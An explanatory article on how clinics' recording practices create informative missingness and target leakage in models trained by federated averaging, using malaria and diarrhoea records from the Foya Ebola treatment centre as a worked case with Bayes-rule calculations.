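# How clinics' recording practices bias models trained across federated health data

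## Federated training and the ways clinical data go missing

Federated learning trains one prediction model across several hospitals or clinics without any of them sharing its patient records. Problems arise when a clinic's habits determine which facts it records. Suppose a treatment centre tests for malaria only after confirming Ebola virus disease (EVD), a practice that *iFedAvg* (Roschewitz, Corinzia and colleagues, 2021) reports from real records. Any malaria result, positive or negative, then shows that the patient has EVD, and a model for diagnosing EVD can learn to rely on the presence of a result instead of signs of the disease.

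### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging, or FedAvg. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed it at Google for mobile phones, but it carries over to hospitals with little change. Each clinic, hospital or treatment centre that takes part is a site, and a server coordinates the sites. The server holds the model, which is a long list of numbers (parameters) that turn a patient's age, symptoms and test results into a prediction. A round of training has four steps:

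1. The server sends the current parameters, $w_t$, to the sites. With phones it picks a random fraction of them each time; a federation of a dozen hospitals can use them all.
2. Each site trains the model on its own patients. It measures how wrong the predictions are (the loss), moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for one or more passes through its records. The step is $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla F_k(w)$, where $F_k$ is the average loss over the patients at site $k$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
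3. Each site returns its new parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$. The records stay where they are.
4. The server averages the returned parameters, and the next round starts from the average.

With $K$ sites, $n_k$ patients at site $k$ and $n$ patients in all, the average is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

If sites are weighted by their number of patients, and a site with 300 patients returns 2.0 for some parameter while a site with 100 returns 0.4, the new value is 1.6. Some implementations, including that of Roschewitz and colleagues, weight every site equally, which would produce 1.2. Equal weighting gives the parameters from a small clinic with unusual recording practices as much weight as those from a large hospital.

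Federated training tries to minimise $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$, the average loss per patient. A parameter that lowers this loss by picking up a clinic's recording practices counts the same as one that lowers it by picking up a symptom of Ebola.

Some federations exchange summary statistics instead of model parameters. *Federated Learning with Incomplete Data* (Vazquez, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for linear regression. Each site sends two small tables of sums, $X^\top X$ and $X^\top Y$, where $X$ holds the inputs and $Y$ the outcome. After this single exchange, the coordinator adds up the tables and computes the same coefficients that a regression on the pooled records would have given.

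### What the server and the other sites can see

The server's operator can read the parameters each site returns and the site's number of patients, which is needed to compute the weighted average. The operator cannot open patient records, and so cannot count how many EVD-negative patients at a site have a malaria result. The other sites usually see only the averaged model.

The parameters do reveal something about the training data. McMahan and colleagues note that an update to a simple text model can show exactly which words a user typed, and Xu, Glicksberg and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning for Healthcare Informatics*, warn that one participant may infer something about another's data from the shared model. *The Privacy Concern*, a TU Berlin course text, states that plain FedAvg is not a privacy mechanism. One common remedy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that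 reveals only the sum of the sites' updates to the server. This protects patients better, but it also hides any site whose parameters look unusual.

None of this leakage helps anyone check the data. The European Union (2025), in a briefing on federated learning, points out that nobody can compare data sources when the data are never brought together, so federations need quality checks built for the purpose. One option it lists is for the server to request statistics about each site's data. A count of malaria entries split by final diagnosis would expose the Ebola centre's habit, but only if someone thinks to ask for it. The centre's own staff can make that count at any time, but they don't have the other sites' figures to compare it with.

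### Personalised models

When sites differ, one set of parameters may fit some of them badly, and *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026) gives this as the reason for personalising part of each site's model. A personalised model commonly has a shared part, which condenses the raw inputs into an intermediate summary, and a private "head", which turns the summary into a prediction. In *FedAPA* (2025), each site uploads the shared parameters after local training and keeps the head. The private part can also come at the input stage. Roschewitz and colleagues give each site its own shift and scale for every input variable and share the rest of the model. A site can also train the finished global model a little further on its own patients, which is one form of what the survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) calls local adaptation. In all these designs, only one site's records shape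 the private parameters. These parameters can adjust to an older population or a differently calibrated machine, but they can adjust just as easily to a rule about who gets a malaria test, and no other site's data will counteract this.

### The missingness indicator and the three mechanisms

Statisticians represent gaps in data with a missingness indicator, $R$, which equals 1 if the site recorded a value for a patient and 0 if it did not. Here, $Y$ is the outcome the model predicts (EVD or no EVD), $X$ is the variable with gaps (the malaria result), and $Z$ is everything the site always records, such as age. The statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data into three mechanisms according to what the probability of $R = 1$ depends on.

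Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the probability that a value is missing does not depend on anything about the patient. *Missing Data in Clinical Research* (Austin, White and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a blood sample that the laboratory lost or damaged.

Data are missing at random (MAR) if the probability that a value is missing depends only on information the record does contain. If doctors order fewer laboratory tests for older patients, and only age affects their decision, the missing results are MAR as long as every record includes the patient's age. The name misleads people, and *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* illustrates the confusion with an imagined dialogue. A clinical researcher objects that blood pressure cannot be missing at random, because doctors measure it more often in older people and heart patients,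 whose pressures tend to be higher. The statistician replies that the data may still be MAR. Measured and unmeasured patients can differ under MAR if recorded facts such as age and heart disease account for the difference.

Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the probability that a value is missing still depends on the value itself after accounting for the rest of the record. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a literature review, gives the example of people with high blood pressure who miss appointments because of headaches, so the readings missing from their records would have been high.

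Austin and colleagues stress that no test on the data can tell MAR from MNAR, because it would need the missing values. Analysts have to judge from knowledge of how the clinic works, which in a federation is usually held by the staff at each site.

### Never recorded, recorded at random, recorded by diagnosis

An empty malaria column can come about in quite different ways. Take an invented site with 100 patients, 40 of whom have EVD.

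| Recording practice | Malaria entries among the 40 with EVD | Malaria entries among the 60 without | EVD rate where the field is filled | EVD rate where it is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one records malaria | 0 | 0 | no such patients | 40% |
| Staff record it for a random half | 20 | 30 | 40% | 40% |
| Staff record it only after confirming EVD | 40 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

If no one at the site records malaria, $R$ is 0 for every patient there and cannot help a model tell those patients apart. The gap is still a practical problem, because ordinary FedAvg needs every site to train a model of the same shape, with the same inputs. Trottet, Doenz and colleagues (2026), in *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*, use the term imperfect interoperability for federations whose sites record different subsets of variables. Across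 sites, a column that is always empty at one site also identifies its patients as coming from there, and if EVD is unusually common at that site, the empty column carries some information about the diagnosis.

If staff record malaria results for a random half of patients, only information about malaria is lost, because the EVD rate is 40% among patients both with and without a recorded result. If staff decide whether to record malaria based on the EVD diagnosis, the recording indicator $R$ becomes a copy of the diagnosis $Y$. The malaria result itself then hardly matters, and one can calculate how far a model's coefficients will shift when it uses $R$ to predict $Y$.

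Most real practices fall between random recording and a perfect copy. *Risks of covid-19 hospital admission and death for people with learning disability*, a study of electronic health records, notes that British general practices are more likely to record body mass index for people who are underweight or overweight, and that a creatinine measurement typically reflects a known kidney problem or a risk of one. Software can create similar patterns. Trottet and colleagues describe decision-support programs that ask clinicians a branching series of questions and collect some variables only if the patient reaches a particular branch, so the presence of such a variable gives some information about where the patient is heading.

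Missingness is informative when the presence or absence of a value is associated with the outcome, whatever the value is. When a doctor orders a test because they suspect a disease, the order is recorded before anyone knows the diagnosis, so a model could in principle use it to make a prediction for the next patient. But if staff order the test after the diagnosis, the order won't yet be in the record when the model has to make its prediction. Using information that exists only because the outcome was already known is called target leakage, and the malaria field at the Ebola centre is an example.

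The usual labels don't fit this case well. Under the definitions that Vazquez and colleagues use, an input whose recording depends on a known outcome is MAR, because the outcome is in the data. Roschewitz and colleagues call such gaps MNAR. The disagreement may arise partly because the diagnosis is in the training records but isn't yet known when a new patient arrives. It is safer to reason from what $R$ depends on than from the label.

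### What software does with a gap

A regression or an ordinary neural network needs a number for every input, so the analyst must either fill in the missing values (imputation) or drop patients with incomplete records (complete-case analysis).

The simplest way to handle missing values is constant fill, which puts the same number in every gap in a field. Roschewitz and colleagues rescale continuous variables to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fill the gaps with 0. They fill gaps in yes-or-no fields with 0.5. Because recorded answers are only ever 0 or 1, 0.5 acts as a third category, "not recorded", which a model can respond to. They intended this, partly because they wanted to detect differences in missingness between sites. A constant can also be a clinical guess. The covid-19 study assumed that people with no recorded body mass index were not obese. After this kind of fill,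 the guessed entries look exactly like the measured ones.

Mean fill replaces each missing value with the average of the recorded values. If the site has already rescaled a continuous variable to a mean of 0, this is the same as filling with 0. Austin and colleagues object that mean fill reduces the variation in the data and ignores relations between variables, such as the tendency of blood pressure to rise with age. With federated data, it is also unclear whose average to use. A site that tests only EVD patients for malaria can supply only the malaria rate among EVD patients, and a site that never tests has no average. More careful methods estimate each missing value from the rest of the record. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for each gap, runs the analysis once on each completed data set and pools the results.

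An analyst can also include $R$ in the model's input as an indicator column, alongside the filled-in values. The covid-19 study did something similar for HbA1c, a blood measure of long-term glucose control, by placing people with diabetes but no HbA1c measurement in a separate group.

The last option is to skip the missing input. Trottet and colleagues build their model out of small modules, one for each variable. The model keeps a running summary of the patient, which each recorded value updates through its own module. If a value is missing, its module does not run, so no invented number enters the calculation. However, skipping does not necessarily hide $R$. Running the malaria module, for example, changes the summary, and later parts of the model may be able to detect that change.

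### How developers measure accuracy

In hold-out testing, developers set some patients aside before training and score the finished model on them. Three measures are common:

- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of patients flagged as ill who really are) and recall (the share of ill patients whom the model flags): $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and, in this formula only, $R$ is recall.
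- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall. Chance level is the share of patients who are ill, so the measure is informative when a disease is rare.

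The source of the held-out patients matters more here than the choice of measure. Roschewitz and colleagues hold out a third of each site's patients, or at least 100. Trottet and colleagues hold out 30% at each site (an internal test) and also keep some facilities out of training entirely (an external test). Patients in an internal test attended the same clinic, under the same recording rules, as the training patients. A model that treats any malaria entry as a sign of EVD will be right about them too, and F1, AUROC and AUPRC will all go up. An external test can catch the error, but only if the new site records malaria differently. When different values are missing in use than in training, or values are missing for different patients, the change is called a missingness shift. One would occur even on the Ebola centre's own ward, because a patient whose diagnosis is still open has no malaria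 entry yet.

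## A documented case: malaria and diarrhoea records at Ebola treatment centres

The centre that recorded malaria results only for patients with confirmed EVD was in Foya, in Lofa County, Liberia. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran it during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. *The impact of malaria coinfection on Ebola virus disease outcomes* (Edwards, Counihan and colleagues, 2021) reports 28,616 suspected, probable and confirmed cases and 11,310 deaths in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Malaria is common in all three countries and begins with similar fever, headache and vomiting, so it was one of the main alternative diagnoses for patients with suspected Ebola. A malaria test result is therefore a sensible input for a model that diagnoses EVD, as long as staff record it the same way for patients with and without EVD.

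### The Ebola Data Platform

Foya's records are now in the Ebola Data Platform, a shared archive at the Infectious Diseases Data Observatory in Oxford. Merson, Yeabah and colleagues (2024), in *The Ebola Data Platform*, report that during the epidemic each organisation chose the variables for the centres it ran, and its staff collected them on paper or electronic forms, mostly as part of routine care. The organisations later submitted their records under the authority of health ministries and public health agencies. By May 2023 the platform held 14,191 records from 22 treatment centres. Because some people appear in more than one dataset, Merson and colleagues estimate that the records cover 13,671 patients. Nineteen of them were treated in Nigeria, and the rest came from the three worst-affected countries.

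The datasets differed in language, units, format and content. Curators at the observatory mapped every variable onto a common data model, removed direct identifiers, and asked the contributing organisations about missing values where they could. They left unresolved inconsistencies for researchers to handle. Diarrhoea therefore has the same name and coding in every dataset, but values that nobody recorded are still missing.

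Many patients' records are incomplete. Nearly every patient has an entry in the platform's table of symptoms and other clinical events, but only 6,317 have vital signs, 6,391 have treatments, and 744 have laboratory results other than tests for microorganisms. Coverage also varies by symptom, with data on lethargy for 10,963 patients but on aching muscles or joints for only 3,201. Of 3,619 female patients with confirmed EVD, 191 are recorded as pregnant and the other 3,428 have no entry for pregnancy. None has a recorded "no", so anyone who analyses only the completed entries would conclude that all of these patients were pregnant.

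Malaria is hard to follow in the platform's summary figures. Merson and colleagues count 7,339 patients with laboratory-confirmed EVD only, 578 with EVD and malaria, 324 with malaria only, and 5,430 as missing. They have no category for patients who tested negative for both diseases, so these patients presumably fall under "missing". "EVD only" presumably combines patients who tested negative for malaria with patients who were never tested for it. Telling these two groups apart requires looking at each centre's records.

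Roschewitz and colleagues used an earlier version of the data, which covered 13,552 patients at 16 centres. They treated each centre as a federated site, although the records were already in one place. When a model's parameters looked odd for a centre, the researchers could therefore check that centre's records to find out why.

The EVD diagnosis task included only patients who had an Ebola test, at centres where at least 2% of patients had the less common result. This left 12 centres, ranging from 137 patients at Nzérékoré to 1,975 at Donka, both in Guinea. The share of patients with EVD ranged from 21% at Makeni to 96% at Kerry Town, both in Sierra Leone. Of Foya's 564 patients, 450 had EVD.

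### What was missing at Foya

Roschewitz and colleagues report the malaria practice in an appendix, where they compare Foya with Kailahun in Sierra Leone (spelled "Kalihun" in the paper). Kailahun recorded no malaria status for anyone. MSF contributed both datasets, so centres of a single organisation could differ in whether they recorded malaria status.

The evidence for the Foya practice is a chart of malaria entries split by diagnosis. Roschewitz and colleagues do not give the number of entries or cite a protocol or staff member to confirm the rule. A separate study provides numbers for the patients with Ebola. In August 2014 the centre ran out of its usual malaria drug for 12 days and prescribed another. *Effect of Artesunate-Amodiaquine on Mortality Related to Ebola Virus Disease* (Gignoux, Azman and colleagues, 2016) uses this switch to compare deaths among patients with confirmed Ebola.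 According to a table of the study's details by Edwards and colleagues, 337 of 381 confirmed patients had a rapid malaria test, and 65 of the tests were positive.

Forty-four of the confirmed patients had no malaria test. If the same holds in the platform's records, an empty malaria field at Foya does not rule out EVD. The drug study included no EVD-negative patients, so it cannot confirm that they had no malaria entries.

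It is also unclear whether Foya's staff never tested the EVD-negative patients or tested them and did not keep the results. The second is realistic, because selective recording can happen long after a patient has gone home. International Medical Corps, a humanitarian organisation that ran five centres in Liberia and Sierra Leone, found many errors when it checked its database against the original charts. Roshania, Mallow and colleagues (2016) report in *Successful Implementation of a Multicountry Clinical Surveillance and Data Collection System* that staff then re-entered the triage data for every admitted patient but, to save resources, re-entered the daily bedside observations and treatments only for patients with EVD. The diagnosis thus determined whose daily records got a second, more careful entry. If something similar happened at Foya, the missing results might still exist on paper,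 but if staff never did the tests, there are no results to recover.

The second finding at Foya is that diarrhoea data are systematically missing for EVD-negative patients. Roschewitz and colleagues report that diarrhoea therefore looks like a clear sign of Ebola there, and that a model trained only on Foya's records, or strongly personalised to them, would score very well by relying on it. They add that the pattern does not hold across the other centres.

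Bias in the diarrhoea records is harder to spot than bias in the malaria records because diarrhoea really is more common in people with Ebola. In the five International Medical Corps centres, 54% of patients with EVD reported diarrhoea at triage, compared with 37% of those without. A clinician would therefore expect a model to give diarrhoea some weight, and would have to ask whether the weight was too large. If staff filled in the field mainly for patients with EVD, most records of "no diarrhoea" also came from those patients, and a model can learn to count the absence of diarrhoea as evidence for the disease.

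### A centre that tested almost everyone

Practice was very different at the centre run by the humanitarian organisation GOAL in Port Loko, Sierra Leone. Staff took blood from every patient on admission for an Ebola test and also ran a rapid malaria test. *Predicting Ebola infection* (Hartley, Young and colleagues, 2017) covers 566 suspected Ebola patients admitted there between December 2014 and November 2015. All 566 have an Ebola result and 543 have a malaria result. Mary-Anne Hartley, the paper's first author, later worked on the federated study.

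Of the 566 patients, 158 had EVD. *Predicting Ebola Severity* (Hartley, Young and colleagues, 2017), a companion paper on the same patients, gives percentages which imply that 145 of these 158 had a malaria result. Of those 145, 35 (24%) had malaria. That leaves 398 EVD-negative patients with a result, about 38% of whom had malaria. One table in the diagnostic study lists 154 such patients and another lists 153, and 153 agrees with the study's total of 188 malaria infections.

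A laboratory in Monrovia, Liberia, tested every blood sample it received from people with suspected Ebola for both Ebola and malaria. *The Merits of Malaria Diagnostics during an Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (de Wit, Falzarano and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for 1,058 people. The laboratory found malaria parasites in 47 of the 306 people with Ebola (15%) and 243 of the 752 without it (32%).

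| Place | EVD-positive patients with a malaria result | EVD-negative patients with a malaria result |
|---|---|---|
| Foya (MSF) | 337 of 381 | none, in the platform's records |
| Kailahun (MSF) | none | none |
| Port Loko (GOAL) | 145 of 158 | 398 of 408 |
| Monrovia laboratory | all 306 | all 752 |

Where staff tested nearly everyone, malaria was evidence against Ebola. At Port Loko, 19% of patients with a positive malaria test had EVD, compared with 31% of patients with a negative one. In Foya's records, every patient with a malaria test result had EVD, whether the result was positive or negative. A model trained at Foya might overstate the real association between diarrhoea and Ebola, but its error with malaria would be worse, because it would treat a positive test as a sign of Ebola when the test should make Ebola less likely.

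The few missing malaria results at Port Loko are also informative. Of the 23 patients without a result, 13 (57%) had EVD, compared with 27% of those with one. Figures in the companion paper imply that 11 of those 13 died. The numbers are small and neither paper explains the gaps, but one plausible reason is that some patients were too ill, or died too soon, for staff to complete the tests. A missing result was thus weakly associated with having Ebola at Port Loko, but with not having it at Foya. A shared model that interprets the missingness indicator the same way at both centres will be wrong at one of them.

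A crude rule based on Foya's pattern would count any malaria entry as a diagnosis of EVD. At Port Loko, it would flag all 543 patients with a malaria result, 398 of them wrongly, and miss the 13 EVD patients without one. At Kailahun, it would flag no one, although 852 of the 1,173 patients in the diagnosis data had EVD. A real model also uses symptoms and would not fail so completely, but its errors would go in the same directions.

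Both kinds of error matter in an Ebola centre, where staff must assign patients to wards before test results arrive. At Port Loko, clinicians sent higher-risk patients to a "probable" ward, and 46% of the patients there later tested negative for EVD. Hartley and colleagues warn that such patients risk catching Ebola from others in the ward. A missed case puts an infectious patient among people who may not have the disease.

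The two 2017 papers and the federated study cover different Port Loko patients. The federated study lists 477 patients under Port Loko, 38% of them with EVD. The platform's data from that district came from International Medical Corps, which had its own centre in the town of Lunsar, and GOAL is not among the contributors that Merson and colleagues list. The GOAL figures show what near-complete testing looked like in the same epidemic, but not how the federation's Port Loko site recorded malaria.

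### Why centres tested and recorded differently

One reason not to test for malaria was that the result often made no difference to treatment. All suspected Ebola patients were to receive antimalarial drugs under the protocol, according to MSF's press release *Ebola* (2016). Hartley and colleagues likewise report that the World Health Organization's standard of care was to give every admitted patient malaria treatment, whatever their malaria status. De Wit and colleagues acknowledge the argument that testing is pointless under such a policy, but reply that the recommendations called for prompt testing after the first treatment, so that staff would know what to do if a patient became too ill to take tablets. Testing everyone would also show whether malaria was rising while the epidemic disrupted efforts to control it.

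Centres also followed different policies. Gignoux and colleagues note that the recommendation was to treat malaria either systematically or after a confirmed diagnosis, and the second option required a test. Practice could depart from protocol too. At Foya, 265 of the 382 confirmed Ebola patients in their study received a prescription for one of the two malaria drugs on admission, and the other 117 did not.

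Testing also took equipment and staff that centres lacked. Laboratories usually stop examining blood for malaria under the microscope during an Ebola outbreak, because this involves handling infectious samples. At the height of the epidemic, most laboratories in Liberia were close to capacity with Ebola tests alone. The Monrovia laboratory avoided both problems by searching for malaria genes in samples already prepared for the Ebola test, which added about 15 minutes. Few treatment centres had such a laboratory next door. A rapid malaria test is much simpler, but someone still has to take the blood.

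*Association between oral antimalarial medication administration and mortality among patients* (Abel, Perera and colleagues, 2022) reports that staff at International Medical Corps centres tested for malaria when they had the resources and thought the result would help. Of 424 patients with EVD, 243 had a malaria test. Results were missing for 46% of the patients who died and 38% of the survivors. Abel and colleagues concluded that the gaps were not random, since patients who died early more often lacked laboratory data. They decided not to correct for the gaps because doing so could introduce its own bias. Availability also varied by location, and Roshania and colleagues obtained malaria results only from Sierra Leone, where the laboratories that did the Ebola tests also tested for malaria.

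The share of confirmed Ebola patients tested for malaria varied widely between studies. Edwards and colleagues list a centre in Conakry, Guinea, that tested all 90 of its patients in 2014. In an earlier outbreak in Isiro, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, only 9 of 52 patients were tested, though many of them never reached a treatment centre.

Protective equipment limited what staff could write down. Anyone who entered the wards wore a sealed suit, hood, mask, goggles, apron and two pairs of gloves, and the heat restricted each round to one or two hours. Paper taken to the bedside counted as contaminated and could not leave the ward, and chlorine from wet gloves slowly destroyed it. Staff at some International Medical Corps centres read the charts aloud across a fence to a colleague, who copied them out. Others photographed the pages across the fence, or used a waterproof camera inside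 the ward and then soaked it in chlorine for 30 minutes. Recording was easier at triage, where staff questioned patients across a barrier from two metres away and kept the forms on the clean side.

Under these conditions, a variable collected at triage was more likely to reach the database than one collected on the ward, and a longer stay gave staff more chances to fill in a form. Length of stay depended heavily on diagnosis. In the same centres, patients who recovered from EVD stayed an average of 14.7 days, compared with 3.6 days for surviving patients without EVD. This difference alone could make Ebola patients' records more complete, even if nobody had adopted a rule to that effect. It may have contributed to the missing diarrhoea entries at Foya, although there is no direct evidence of this.

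The number of patients added to the strain. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that about 100 people with confirmed Ebola were arriving each week at the Foya centre, which had started as a 10-bed isolation unit. A centre in that position has good reason to use its tests and its clerks' time on patients known to have the disease.

Finally, the centres had no standard form. International Medical Corps ran all five and used similar treatment protocols, yet the centres collected different variables in different formats, and some changed their forms during the epidemic. Roshania and colleagues give three reasons: local rules required government-approved triage forms, there was no time to agree on a common one, and no one had good evidence about which facts were worth collecting. Questions about recent travel and eating bush meat appeared in only one of the two countries. Some forms listed "red injected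 eyes", others "conjunctivitis" or "hemorrhagic eyes", and the analysts had to merge these into "red eyes". Staff entered the data in Microsoft Access at some centres and in Excel at others.

The platform's partners have since developed a core case record form for Ebola, with variable names that follow the common data model. A shared form can ensure that every site asks about malaria and diarrhoea, but staff may still not record an answer for every patient, as happened at Foya even though the malaria field was there.

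### How much the case can prove

The Foya records show that, in real clinical data, a site's recording practice can unintentionally link the presence of a value to the diagnosis, and that this link can remain after careful curation. It occurred with two variables at one centre. One of them, diarrhoea, is an ordinary symptom that most developers would include without hesitation.

Roschewitz and colleagues chose Foya and Kailahun as illustrations. They did not publish a count of missing values by diagnosis for every variable at every centre, so the share of sites or variables with this pattern is unknown. Emergency wards under biohazard controls are also an extreme setting, and ordinary hospitals may have milder or different patterns.

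Roschewitz and colleagues do not document harm. On malaria, they say only that a personalised model "might overfit" with detrimental consequences, and on diarrhoea, that a falsely learned pattern could lead to misdiagnosis. They trained their models on archived records as a proof of concept and did not report using them on patients. They also did not isolate the effect of the malaria field. They could have done this by training the same model with and without the field and testing both versions on patients whose malaria field was as it would have been before the Ebola result arrived.

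A drop in accuracy at a new centre would not settle the question either, because symptom-based Ebola scores can fail for many reasons. Ingelbeen, De Weggheleire and colleagues (2018), in *Symptom-Based Ebola Risk Score for Ebola Virus Disease, Conakry, Guinea*, tested a published score based on six symptoms, including diarrhoea. Its developers had reported an AUROC of 0.83, but among 2,311 patients in Conakry it reached 0.58, little better than chance. Recording practices might be part of the cause, but so might a different mix of other illnesses or patients arriving at a different stage of the disease. Another score that uses diarrhoea transferred well. Its AUROC was 0.75 in rural Liberia, where its developers built it, and Hartley and colleagues measured 0.77 at Port Loko.

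## Mathematical analysis: how a recording practice becomes a predictor

Bayes' rule can separate what a malaria result indicates about Ebola from what a clinic's recording habit adds. The calculation is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a patient has Ebola divided by the probability that they don't. A probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4.

### Bayes' rule for a record with gaps

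Before anyone looks at the malaria field, the odds that a patient at site $k$ has EVD are the number of patients there with EVD divided by the number without it. If the field contains a result $x$, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by two factors:

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid R=1,x,k)}{P(Y=0\mid R=1,x,k)}=\frac{P(Y=1\mid k)}{P(Y=0\mid k)}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(R=1\mid Y=1,k)}{P(R=1\mid Y=0,k)}}_{\text{recording factor}}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(x\mid Y=1,R=1,k)}{P(x\mid Y=0,R=1,k)}}_{\text{result factor}}$$

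The result factor compares how common the result $x$ is among recorded patients with and without EVD, which is the medical information a developer hopes the model will learn. The recording factor compares how often staff record a malaria result at all in the two groups, and it depends on the clinic's rules. If the field is empty, there is no result to use, and the odds are multiplied only by the ratio of the probabilities of an empty field, $P(R=0\mid Y=1,k)/P(R=0\mid Y=0,k)$.

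Suppose staff record malaria for 80% of patients with EVD. If they also record it for 80% of patients without EVD, the recording factor is 1, and the presence of an entry gives no information about whether a patient has EVD. If they record it for 20% of patients without EVD, the factor is 4, and if they record it for 1%, the factor is 80. A new clinic policy could change these numbers overnight without any change in either disease.

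The same formula accounts for age and symptoms ($Z$) if every probability is calculated among patients with the same $Z$. If staff decide whom to test by age alone, the recording factor is 1 among patients of the same age, so $R$ adds no predictive information to a model that includes age.

At Foya the denominator of the recording factor is zero, because no EVD-negative patient has a malaria entry. The odds become infinite, so any entry makes EVD certain, regardless of the patient's symptoms or how rare the disease is. The result factor is undefined, because there are no EVD-negative patients with a recorded malaria result to compare with. Foya's records therefore contain no information about whether malaria makes EVD more or less likely.

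A zero also affects training. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, adds a contribution from each input to get the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds). If every patient with an entry has EVD, a larger coefficient on $R$ always fits the records better, so no finite value is best. In practice, training stops after a set number of steps, which leaves the coefficient large but finite. By then the model predicts EVD for the recorded patients with near certainty. Each patient's influence on the coefficients is proportional to the model's error for that patient, so the recorded patients contribute almost nothing to further training, and the model learns about symptoms from the others.

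### Foya's 564 patients

The number of Foya patients with a malaria entry is unknown. The example below assumes that 80% of the 450 EVD-positive patients have one. It also assumes that none of the 114 others do, based on the chart that Roschewitz and colleagues published. The real share of EVD-positive patients with an entry may have been higher than 80%, since the study of malaria drugs at Foya found tests for 88% of confirmed patients.

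| Malaria field | With EVD | Without EVD | Total | Share with EVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 360 | 0 | 360 | 100% |
| Empty | 90 | 114 | 204 | 44% |
| All patients | 450 | 114 | 564 | 80% |

The rule "recorded means Ebola" correctly classifies the 360 recorded patients and the 114 without EVD, or 474 of 564 (84%), with no false positives. Its AUROC is 0.90, although it uses no symptoms and ignores whether the malaria test was positive. Its F1 is 0.89, but predicting EVD for every patient gives the same F1 because the disease was so common at Foya.

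At triage, where a diagnostic model would be useful, no patient has a confirmed diagnosis yet, so no patient has a malaria entry. The same rule identifies none of the 450 cases there, and its accuracy falls to 20%, the share of patients who don't have EVD.

A model that also uses symptoms would fail less badly. At Foya an empty field multiplies the odds of EVD by 0.2, because 20% of patients with EVD and 100% of patients without it have no entry. At triage the field is empty for everyone, so the model lowers every patient's odds. A patient with unremarkable symptoms gets a probability of 44% instead of the correct 80%. Weighting the two diagnoses to count equally, as Roschewitz and colleagues did, can make the error worse. If each site calculates its own weights, the same patient gets 17%.

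Because the error is the same for every patient, it might not change their ranking. If the model adds the contribution of the empty field to that of the symptoms, the sickest-looking patients still get the highest scores, and the AUROC at triage can be fairly high. The error does harm when staff apply a cut-off, such as sending everyone above 50% to the ward for probable cases.

### Target leakage

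The malaria entry at Foya is a case of target leakage because of its timing, which the formula above leaves out. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives an example with different timing. Doctors want to know whether an injured patient takes blood thinners, but a patient with a severe brain injury may be unable to tell them. A patient whose medication field is blank is therefore more likely to have a brain injury. The recording factor is again far from 1, but the field is already blank when the doctor first sees the patient, before any scan. A model could legitimately use the blank field to make predictions for new patients, as long as staff keep asking about medication in the same way.

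A finished table of records shows which fields have values, but unless it also has reliable entry times, it doesn't show whether staff filled in a field before or after the diagnosis. Catoire and colleagues warn that developers can create the problem themselves when they reduce gaps in the training data by including measurements that won't be available when the model is in use.

### The same field at Port Loko

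At GOAL's centre in Port Loko, where staff tested almost everyone, the counts that Hartley and colleagues published are enough to calculate every factor.

| Malaria field | Odds before | Recording factor | Result factor | Odds after | Probability of EVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foya, any result | 3.95 | infinite | undefined | infinite | 100% |
| Foya, empty | 3.95 | 0.20 | none | 0.79 | 44% |
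| Port Loko, positive | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 19% |
| Port Loko, negative | 0.39 | 0.94 | 1.23 | 0.45 | 31% |
| Port Loko, empty | 0.39 | 3.36 | none | 1.30 | 57% |

A positive malaria test at Port Loko lowers the odds of Ebola by about 40%, and nearly all of this reduction comes from the result itself. The recording factor for filled fields is close to 1, as expected when staff test almost everyone. The factor for empty fields is large, but it is estimated from only 23 patients.

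In a logistic regression with $R$ as its only input, the coefficient on $R$ would be $-1.27$ at Port Loko, while at Foya it would keep rising as long as training continued.

### How a gap reaches the model

With the 0.5 fill that Roschewitz and colleagues used, the malaria input $v$ is 0 for a negative test, 1 for a positive test and 0.5 for no entry. Their model has no separate indicator column, but the indicator is easy to recover from these three values:

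$$R = 2\,|v-0.5|$$

This equals 1 for either result and 0 for a gap. A neural network can produce the same V-shaped response with its hidden units, which are small functions between input and output. The Ebola model had two layers of them, with 128 and 64 units, and each unit applied an S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of its inputs. One unit can switch on as the input rises from 0 to 0.5, and another as it rises from 0.5 to 1. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a signal that appears only at 0.5, the value for a missing entry. If the next layer gives this signal a negative weight, the model has learned to treat a missing entry as evidence against Ebola.

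Other fill values carry the signal too. Catoire and colleagues discuss a theorem by Le Morvan and colleagues which shows that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, almost any fixed rule for filling gaps, including zero or the mean, leads to the best prediction obtainable from the values and the pattern of gaps together. At Foya, about 19% of malaria tests were positive, so mean fill would put 0.19 in every gap. No measured entry equals 0.19, so a flexible model can single those patients out. *Missing Data Imputation for Prediction* recommends making filled values as conspicuous as possible, which is sensible for accuracy if the reasons for gaps never change, but also makes a recording habit like Foya's as easy as possible to learn.

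A linear model has more trouble because it multiplies $v$ by one coefficient, so its score for 0.5 always lies halfway between its scores for 0 and 1. It therefore cannot rate an empty field below both a positive and a negative test, as fitting Foya's records requires. *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* explains that linear models are generally less suited than decision trees to data with gaps, because such data mix ordinary numbers with categories (recorded or missing).

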